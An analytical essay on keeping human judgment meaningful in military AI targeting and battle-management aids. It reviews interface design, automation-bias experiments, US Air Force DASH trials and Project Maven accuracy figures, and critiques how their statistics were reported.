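Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, would rule out veto windows for strikes. They want people to be able to contest a model's output, trace where it came from and escalate doubtful cases. The output must also never trigger the use of force by itself, a property they call "non-self-execution".

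A shared decision system can be designed in six layers. One records where the data came from and how uncertain it is, and another holds the AI models, which produce summaries and options but not commands. A third, owned by the state, decides which model handles a task and when a case must go to a more senior person. The fourth checks the models' output against the rules and sends it to human reviewers. At the fifth, only people with authority can turn that output into action. The sixth records the model version, the rules applied and what the humans did, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision and engineers can restore an earlier version.

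Wei and Shu developed this design in response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their main concern is that a supplier could change or withdraw a model an army depends on, so they make the models replaceable. They note that stopping when a model becomes unavailable may be safer than carrying on without checks, but an army also needs something to use in its place. Replacing a model keeps the rules and records intact, although officers still have to learn the new model's mistakes.

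Under this design, a machine can't fire just because nobody replied. But a tired officer can still approve everything, and a state that owns the rules can make them as loose as it likes. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and withhold the internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders can judge the principles but can't test the system.

### What the reviewer sees

In 35 seconds, the major can read 140 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, with no time left to think about them, so the screen can't show everything. The AutoPractices Project describes this as a trade-off between giving people enough information and overloading them, and warns that small choices about the display can have "domino effects" on later decisions.

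The most useful facts are those that could change the decision. "Ammunition store, 94 percent" shows the major the model's confidence in its own label. It would be more useful to know that the photograph is 19 days old, that no second source supports the label, and that a drone filmed people carrying flour out of the building yesterday. These facts fit into about thirty words. The AutoPractices Project similarly recommends showing which data points led the software to select a target. Wei and Shu would add the model's version and the rules that shaped the result, which matter more to an investigator than to someone with half a minute left to decide.

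Contrary evidence is the hardest of these to supply. If a model can't distinguish flour sacks from ammunition crates, it won't report the sacks as a reason for doubt. That evidence has to come from a different sensor, a different model or a person. The screen should also show which areas the sensors couldn't see, because "no people detected" means little if a wall blocked the camera's view. Soldiers who tried out a robot dog for van Diggelen and colleagues pointed out that its camera, 70 centimetres above the ground, could miss victims or objects that a standing person would notice.

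The AutoPractices Project favours interfaces that offer several courses of action and do not nudge the user towards one. Offering several options helps only if they differ in ways that matter. If an interface lists only three aircraft that could bomb the same warehouse, the officer using it cannot choose to wait or to take another photograph. The interface should list those options too, and make them as easy to select as the strike.

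Some of the toolkit's advice conflicts. It suggests interfaces that adapt to the user's stress and fatigue, but also notes that interfaces are more predictable when they don't keep changing. A display that hides details when the major is tired might prevent overload, but it might also hide the information about the flour. Showing more reasons doesn't guarantee that people catch more errors, so researchers have run experiments on explanations and forced checks.

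### Refusing, escalating and stopping

Wei and Shu require that an officer be able to reject an output without disrupting the workflow. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a form with six boxes, an officer with a queue of outputs to review will learn to approve them. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and a written reason can wait until the end of the shift.

The AutoPractices Project lists measures for when one refusal isn't enough: slowing the system, overriding it, switching it off, or having several operators review a decision. If two officers each miss 20 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of errors will get past both. But officers who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may read less carefully because the first has already approved. The second officer should therefore see different evidence and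 shouldn't know what the first decided.

Automatic escalation sends doubtful or dangerous cases to someone more senior. It depends on the software detecting the doubt, and it can move the backlog from a major to a general. Designers must still decide what the system does by default if the general can't answer in time.

A halt needs equally careful design. Stopping the recommendation software doesn't recall a missile in flight, and switching off a whole air defence system because of one bad label could leave a city exposed. A better design would let an officer suspend one class of target, such as "ammunition stores identified from satellite images", while everything else continues. The order should name who may do this without asking permission, because a major who must first convince the commander who set the pace may not try.

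A refusal should also reach the people who can fix its cause. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) proposed two remedies for "nominal" control, or rubber-stamping: channels that connect users with people who worked on the system at earlier stages, and records that pass concerns up the chain of command. If three officers on different shifts reject warehouses because the model has confused sacks with crates, and nobody collects their reasons, the fourth officer won't know about the error. Bode also recognises that such channels work only where people can report bad news without harming their careers.

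### Testing the whole team

Soldiers have tried very few of these designs. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to a laboratory, where they walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. In the scenario, each team had three soldiers and five unarmed robot dogs, which searched for victims or gathered intelligence. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values that should guide such a mission.

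Participants wanted meaningful control, but several did not want the heavy workload of approving the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they couldn't tell what it was doing. In response, the researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show each robot's location and activity, and suggested more prior control as one way to reduce the workload. This was a sensible use of a small trial. However, the trial did not compare the ten patterns, since the researchers had not yet chosen any of them for the teams. It also did not require anyone to approve a strike.

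Their chapter proposes three measures for later tests: whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision, and whether they afterwards find the team's decisions ethically acceptable. The second is the most important for targeting, because an officer can feel fully in control while approving bad recommendations, and may find a strike acceptable afterwards only because nobody has told them who was in the building.

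The AutoPractices toolkit draws on a broader base but has not been tested in a trial. Its 54 practices come from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 participants from every region of the world, including people with technical, military and legal backgrounds. This is good evidence of what experienced people consider wise, but it can't establish which practices reduce mistakes, or by how much. Each organisation has to set its own priorities, so an army with money for only five of the practices gets little help in choosing them.

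The toolkit's advice on testing, however, is sound. It recommends that intended users take part, that testers include unexpected situations as well as planned ones, and that independent experts check suppliers' claims. Engineers should retest after an update. The toolkit also warns against treating legal and ethical tests as a checklist for getting the product delivered. For a targeting team, a test with planted errors at the usual pace and hours should also include a lost radio link and an officer who doesn't answer, because the defaults matter in those situations.

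Testing has to continue once the system is in use, and override rates are an easy place to start. The overall rate doesn't show whether the software is good or the officers are inattentive, but comparing quiet and busy hours can help. Suppose officers refuse 40 of 400 recommendations when fewer than five files are waiting, but only 8 of 400 when more than twenty are. A longer queue shouldn't make the software more accurate, so the drop from 10 percent to 2 percent probably comes from the officers.

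An innocent explanation may be that busy hours coincide with enemy attacks, when more of the lorries really are launchers. To check, the headquarters can draw 100 approved files at random from each period and give them to fresh reviewers who have no deadline and don't know which period a file came from. If they find two bad approvals from the quiet hours and ten from the busy ones, the commander has good reason to cut the flow of recommendations before the next busy night.

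## Controlled experiments on following a machine's advice

When officers reject fewer recommendations on busy nights, their headquarters has to recheck old files to find out whether they stopped reading. Experimenters can test this more directly because they choose which advice will be wrong, assign it at random, and count how often people accept it.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The main experiment on automation bias among future officers began as a survey of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. They then had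 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds, the last five of which were harder.

After each answer, a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. Participants read on the screen that the team member had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was either right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

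Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The explanation is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right.

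Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their two competing hypotheses were that cadets would be more prone to automation bias, because fast-moving battles reward officers who delegate to machines, or less prone to it, because of their training.

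### What the cadets did

| Percentage of rounds | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the first answer, according to the paper's text | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Changed the first answer, according to its descriptive tables | 23 | 14 |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in training | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm (automation bias) | 9.0 | 3.9 |
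| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice | 18.2 | 8.3 |
| Rejected correct advice from the algorithm (algorithm aversion) | 45.1 | 44.4 |

Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public by both sets of rates in the paper, but the size of the rates is uncertain. The text gives 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for the public, while the descriptive tables give 0.14 and 0.23. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tables seem to use the same measure as the nine-country study, where the average was also 0.23. The rates in the text are about half as large for both groups, so they probably include fewer kinds of change or are averaged over more rounds, but the paper does not show which.

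The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested (a rate of 0.085) than when told it was still in training (0.046), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, however, the description carried no information, because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, so an army that wants its officers to do the same has to make sure such claims are true, especially when they come from the supplier.

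Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors only in the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture. The public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9.0 percent of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets.

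The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 looks too large for that. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and an algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, or about 524 rounds. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those, or 262.

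The total therefore probably includes rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet kept it, which the paper's coding would count as rejecting correct advice. If the total does include those rounds, 44 percent can't be the true rate of aversion, because correct advice would have contradicted the cadets in only about a quarter of the rounds even if they had been guessing. Aversion may still have been more common than automation bias, but the study gives little support for the paper's conclusion that cadets were just as averse as the public. The finding on automation bias is sounder because it counts people who had the right answer and gave it up.

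### Why the cadets might have done better

The cadets may have shown less automation bias because they were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, about what they would have scored by guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it. But such an adjustment is less reliable when the groups differ as much as these did.

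The cadets were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but they were more worried about its dangers and more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the results but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, and all of them attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They took the survey three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but experience with chatbots' mistakes could still make people warier of an algorithm's advice. Giving the training to a random half of the cadets before the test would separate its effect from these other differences.

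The experiment may also understate how often the cadets would follow bad advice at work. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, and the screen then reminded them of what they had chosen. An officer using targeting software often sees the label first, with no earlier judgment to defend. The advice in the experiment was also right only about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has better reason than a cadet in the experiment to trust the next one, and is probably less likely to check it.

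The cadets also didn't have thirty more aircraft waiting. The median participant finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, and a mistake had no consequences. The study couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. The West Point results do show that automation bias isn't equally strong in everyone who uses a machine, and that future officers are not necessarily more prone to it than civilians.

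### Strike approvals and rifle shots

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to actual targeting. It describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a military decision-support system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

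The study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But it doesn't show whether the participants trusted the software the right amount. They were too suspicious if it deserved as much trust as the human analysts, but right to hesitate if it was less reliable. Schneier (2026) published the study's abstract on a security blog in *AI for Military Support*, and one reader wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew that researchers were studying them. The question is fair, because an officer who expects someone to examine each answer has a reason to look careful that may be missing on a night shift.

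In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched short films showing the view through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In the films, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, approached friendly soldiers. The trainees had to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision.

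The trainees probably found it easier to ignore the software because they could usually see the object for themselves and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. In the clearer films of the first series, it would have missed an effect of the labels about a quarter as large as the effect of what the stranger was carrying. Still, both this experiment and the West Point study suggest that people resist a machine's advice fairly well when they can check it with their own eyes. An officer can't do that when the advice is about what is inside a warehouse and the satellite image shows only the roof.

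### What officers say about trust

Surveys can reach more senior officers, but they record opinions about machines rather than decisions made with them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in invented military technologies that used AI. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technologies, including their purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, and who regulated them, which makes it possible to estimate each feature's separate effect on trust.

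On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for technologies used to collect intelligence and lower for those used to strike. The officers also trusted machines more when people kept some control and when the machines came under international regulation. Lushenko (2024) wrote in *Trust but verify* that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-equal adversary. The officers seem cautious rather than opposed, since their average trust was above the midpoint of the scale even for the least precise technologies.

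These preferences are reasonable, but they don't predict what an officer will do with a particular recommendation. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned that officers who approve of these technologies do not always trust them. An officer who doubts the software may still approve its target because the commander wants the list finished, and one who generally trusts it may refuse a strike because a photograph shows children in the yard.

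### Time pressure in civilian pathology

The effect of time pressure is easier to study in medicine. In a civilian experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the images again, this time with an AI system's estimates. In both sessions, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

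The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from the AI. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. The experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Those with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

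The errors didn't become more frequent under time pressure, but this is weak evidence that hurry is harmless. With 28 experts and 20 images, there were 560 assisted estimates, half under time pressure, so each half contained at most about 20 such errors. The study could easily have missed a 50 percent increase. Some experts would also have changed their estimates after two weeks without any help from the AI, so the 7 percent may partly reflect ordinary inconsistency. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that people rely on automation more when they hurry, while others found that they rely on it less.

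Because the experts gave percentages instead of a yes or a no, the researchers could also look at partial reliance. A common measure in this kind of research is the weight that a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill 10 civilians, the software estimates 2, and the officer settles on 6. The weight on the software's estimate is (6 − 10) ÷ (2 − 10), or 0.5, so the officer has moved halfway toward it. The software has lowered the officer's estimate by four deaths, which is a mistake if the building is full of people. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this change because nobody formally accepted the software's answer.

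Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to information because it came first or stands out. But it is sensible to move about halfway towards the estimate of an independent adviser who is as accurate as oneself, and further towards that of a more accurate one. The increase under time pressure is stronger evidence of a problem, because the AI was no more accurate when the experts had less time. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of overloaded reviewers predicts a similar effect, although the experts in this study faced a deadline rather than a queue.

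### When people know something the machine doesn't

The most encouraging result comes from American child protection, where workers also have to make serious decisions quickly. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases of reported abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers had to decide within minutes which families to investigate. For a random share of the families, the teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, predicting the risk that the authorities would later place the child in foster care. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

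Children in the group with the algorithm had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about as many families as before, but chose them better. They didn't simply pick the highest-scoring families. Their notes suggest that by summarising a family's history, the algorithm freed them to discuss things it had less data on, such as who was living in the home and what had recently changed. The improvement was mostly in complicated cases.

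Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have done if it had decided alone, and concluded that the teams with the algorithm probably did better. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, so they couldn't test this directly, and the comparison is less certain than the fall in injuries.

The trial shows that human review can be more than a formality, even in decisions that take minutes. But the conditions were favourable, because the teams of social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, they discussed each case together, and the algorithm didn't increase the number of cases. Targeting software often produces more recommendations for the same number of reviewers. To have information that the software lacks, an officer needs a separate source, such as a local liaison officer who knows that families have been sleeping in the warehouse.

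This helps to explain why human-AI teams do badly in so many other experiments. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. Most of these studies were civilian, and an average over such different tasks can't predict how one headquarters will perform. Still, the results are a reason to worry about targeting software that keeps improving while its users have only the same information it has. The users will have less and less to contribute, and more opportunities to override it wrongly.

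An army deciding whether to give officers the software should compare their decisions with and without it. To learn whether the officers' review protects anyone, the army has to compare their decisions with what the software would have done alone. A supplier can truthfully advertise that officers decide better with the software even if their review adds nothing to the software's own decisions.

### Testing the remedies

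Explanations are the most popular remedy. In the Israeli study, participants given more detailed information were as willing to approve strikes recommended by the software as those recommended by human analysts. *Black Box Warfare* also reports that such features led people to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. Equal willingness is a good result if the software's targets are as reliable as the analysts'. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve every recommendation would reduce algorithm aversion while increasing automation bias. To show that explanations improve judgment, an experiment has to include them with both right and wrong recommendations, and find that they lead people to refuse more of the wrong ones without refusing more of the right ones.

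Some explanations will probably fail such a test. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users think critically about the output and verify it independently. For the warehouse, that would favour asking the officer to compare two photographs over displaying a paragraph about how the model works.

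Another remedy is to make people give their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both the West Point cadets and the pathologists did this, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much it helped. It would also take a lot of time in a busy headquarters. If each independent judgment takes an extra five minutes, 1,000 recommendations would take an extra 83 hours. Requiring it for only a random tenth would take about eight. The officers wouldn't know beforehand which files would come without a label. This wouldn't directly protect the other 900 decisions, but it would keep the officers in practice and show the headquarters how well they judge on their own, and it might reveal that their judgment was getting worse.

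Training is harder to assess, because courses differ and people who have taken them usually differ from those who haven't. One way to test it is to ask people to predict what the machine will do. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment with a surveillance game that compares ways of getting to know an AI partner before a mission. The experiment includes a quiz on the AI's behaviour, such as whether it would choose a distant cluster of targets over a single one nearby. An army could similarly show officers ten photographs and ask which ones the targeting software is likely to mislabel. Knowing this is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because an officer can use it to decide what to check in the few minutes available.

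The West Point and Australian experiments presented one aircraft or one film at a time, so they can't show how a growing queue affects any of these remedies. A fairly small experiment could. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same files and software, with three recommendations waiting on one group's screens and thirty on the other's. If the first group missed 20 percent of the planted errors and the second missed 30 percent, the researchers would need about 290 planted errors in each group, or 58 officers with five errors each, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need somewhat more officers, because some miss more errors than others, but the total would still be only about half the number of people who took part at West Point.

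## Military trials of AI planning and targeting aids

The US Air Force runs a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, in which trained crews try the kind of software they might use in a war. Laboratory experiments seldom do this. Each DASH brings air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, to an office in Las Vegas for two weeks. The crew first works through a simulated battle with its usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then write an AI aid, and the crew tries it in similar battles. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the events and keeps them unclassified so that companies and allies can take part.

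### April 2025: which actions are possible

Four company teams and the squadron's own coders worked with American and Canadian battle managers in the first DASH. The software had to recommend actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. Henley (2025) reports in an official Air Force article, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that crews using the software made decisions seven times faster. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

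The crews had the software only in the later battles, after they had practised on a similar battle and talked with the developers. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, though probably not most of it. The squadron could find out how much by having some crews fight the later battles without the software.

### July 2025: 6,000 options in an hour

In the second DASH, six companies and the squadron's team built software to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. A single strike can require weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them, as one battle manager explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

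Published estimates of the software's speed advantage differ widely. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs DASH, said that crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. The two officers were probably measuring different things.

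These figures don't measure how much time a crew saves. Suppose the software takes eight seconds and an officer then spends two minutes choosing a plan. The whole decision takes 128 seconds instead of 16 minutes, so it is 7.5 times faster. Even instant software would save only eight more seconds, so a commander who wants a much larger gain would have to shorten the two minutes the officer spends choosing.

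According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. That is about 300 per problem, and one person reading all of one program's solutions within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Battle managers did not have to read them all, because the software gave them a list ranked by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, often with reasons. An officer who read only the top five for each problem would have 36 seconds per option, enough to consider a simple one, but no one would review the other 5,900 or so.

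Software can rank bad options lower only if it can tell that they are bad. Claude said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that some plans in July used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some experiments produced wrong decisions because the Air Force hadn't supplied weather data. Without that data, software might put the same unsuitable weapon in all five of its top options.

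One company's results suggest that many errors shared a cause. About 70 percent of its recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At that rate, a list of 300 options would contain about 90 invalid ones, more than 60 of them due to the same fault. A long list therefore protects less against error than it would if the errors were independent.

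Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, while Claude stressed that not all of its plans were viable and that the mistakes were subtle. Both can be right, because crews make mistakes too. However, the software produced 30 times as many options as crews did without it. At the same error rate, it would also produce 30 times as many bad options, which the ranking or the officer would have to screen out.

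Neither Henley nor DefenseScoop identifies who decided which options were valid. At one minute each, judging 12,000 solutions would take 200 hours, so the scorers probably used a sample or an automatic check. An automatic check without weather data would approve an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. According to DefenseScoop, the host squadron analyses the results, although it also enters its own software team. Its officers describe DASH as an experiment rather than a test that people expect to pass, which is a good attitude for developing software. But before anyone uses the scores to justify buying the software, outside experts should judge the plans without knowing which ones came from a machine.

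### September 2025: 97 percent against 48

British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for the third DASH, in which software drafted whole plans, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. The problems ranged from an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that crews working without AI took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool's plans were 97 percent viable and valid. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

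Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Crews had about 20 pages to absorb beforehand, and one participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten the narratives so that its software could use them. War also brings stress and unfamiliar problems, so a tool that copes with them is valuable, but the tools' lead over the crews would probably be smaller on work the crews knew well.

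The 97 percent is also the score of the best tool, picked after the event, whereas the 48 percent describes the crews generally. A buyer who had to choose a tool beforehand should expect a lower score. The result is also weak evidence that developers had fixed the weather problem, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather and people announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

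The published results from 2025 cover crews and software separately much better than they cover the two together:

| DASH | Crew alone | Software alone | Crew using software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | No figures | Three times as many valid solutions as crews; similar errors | Seven times faster; no error rate |
| July | Three plans in 16 minutes | Ten plans in eight seconds; similar errors | Faster; no error rate |
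| September | 48% valid, in 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid, in under a minute | No figures |

Armed forces that intend to keep a person in charge of the decision most need the missing error rates. With software at 97 percent and crews at 48, it isn't obvious that the crew's review would improve the result.

Wrongly rejecting a plan does less harm than wrongly rejecting a target. If an officer wrongly rejects one of ten plans, nine remain, and the force may lose only a little time. A reviewer can therefore be suspicious of plans without doing much harm, provided that the plans really differ and the reviewer can recognise a bad one.

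Operators find it hardest to recognise a bad plan where the software is most useful, which is when it suggests options they don't know well. At the July event, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He valued software that suggested things he wouldn't have thought of, but said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would probably also struggle to notice if the software used one of them wrongly. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle management programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that uses should be narrow at first, so that people have a fair idea of what the answer should look like. Narrow uses are better for checking the software than the September format, which gave crews problems they hadn't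 trained for.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical when she arrived in September, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Greater trust isn't a benefit in itself, but her remark suggests that crews were improving the plans as well as choosing between them. The time crews needed to finish the drafts would be a better guide to the tools' value than the seconds the tools took to produce them.

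### 2026: several tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. One program recommended actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third built the full plan. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that six companies and the squadron's coders supplied the software, and that members of the Space Force joined the crews. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that early trends showed much faster decisions, but the overall analysis was still under way.

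Linking programs lets their errors accumulate. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent. A later program might catch an earlier mistake, but it might also build a sound plan around the wrong action. The crews saw the same screen whichever companies' programs were running, which made the system easier to use but could also make it harder to learn which mistakes each program tends to make.

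Another DASH followed in July 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the task was again to recommend actions against targets and draft plans quickly. A Space Force member led the mixed crew, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. These changes were a useful addition because a plan that was lawful and authorised at the start could stop being so. The article quotes the lead scientist as saying that a well-designed team can free an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures.

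Ohlund expects the human role to shrink. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a human on the loop as someone who makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made all the recommendations and put them in order. By the usual definition, that person is still in the loop. The label matters less than the loss of planning work, because an officer who helped build a plan knows which alternatives the team rejected and why, while one who receives a finished list has to work that out from the screen.

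### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's best-known result comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper from the research centre CSET, reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

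The two numbers may cover different kinds of people. The 20 worked in the cell itself, but the wording doesn't make clear whether all 2,000 did or whether many supported it from elsewhere. The 20 also had outside support, as at least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system. A fair comparison would include everyone whose work the cell needed on a given day.

"Performance" is also ambiguous, because Probasco makes the comparison without giving the number of targets processed, the time per target or the error rate for either group. The 2003 cell was working in a war, with moving targets and enemy fire, while the corps was in an exercise. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise, mainly to learn how the corps had built the system. The interviews and observation are good evidence that experienced users found Maven a great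 help, but much weaker evidence that 20 people can replace 2,000 without missing more errors, especially if some of the 2,000 had been checking one another's work.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 did nothing else and only one person looked at each target, each decision would get 72 seconds. Dismissing a target counts towards the total just as choosing one does, so officers have less reason to approve a doubtful target.

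Soldiers in the exercises also noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because the developers were nearby. This case doesn't show how many wrong labels the soldiers missed before they noticed the pattern.

### How well Maven recognises objects

In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier figure of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and types of building, one week into the first combat trials. The tests probably used different images and objects, so the lower figure in the later tests doesn't mean that the software got worse.

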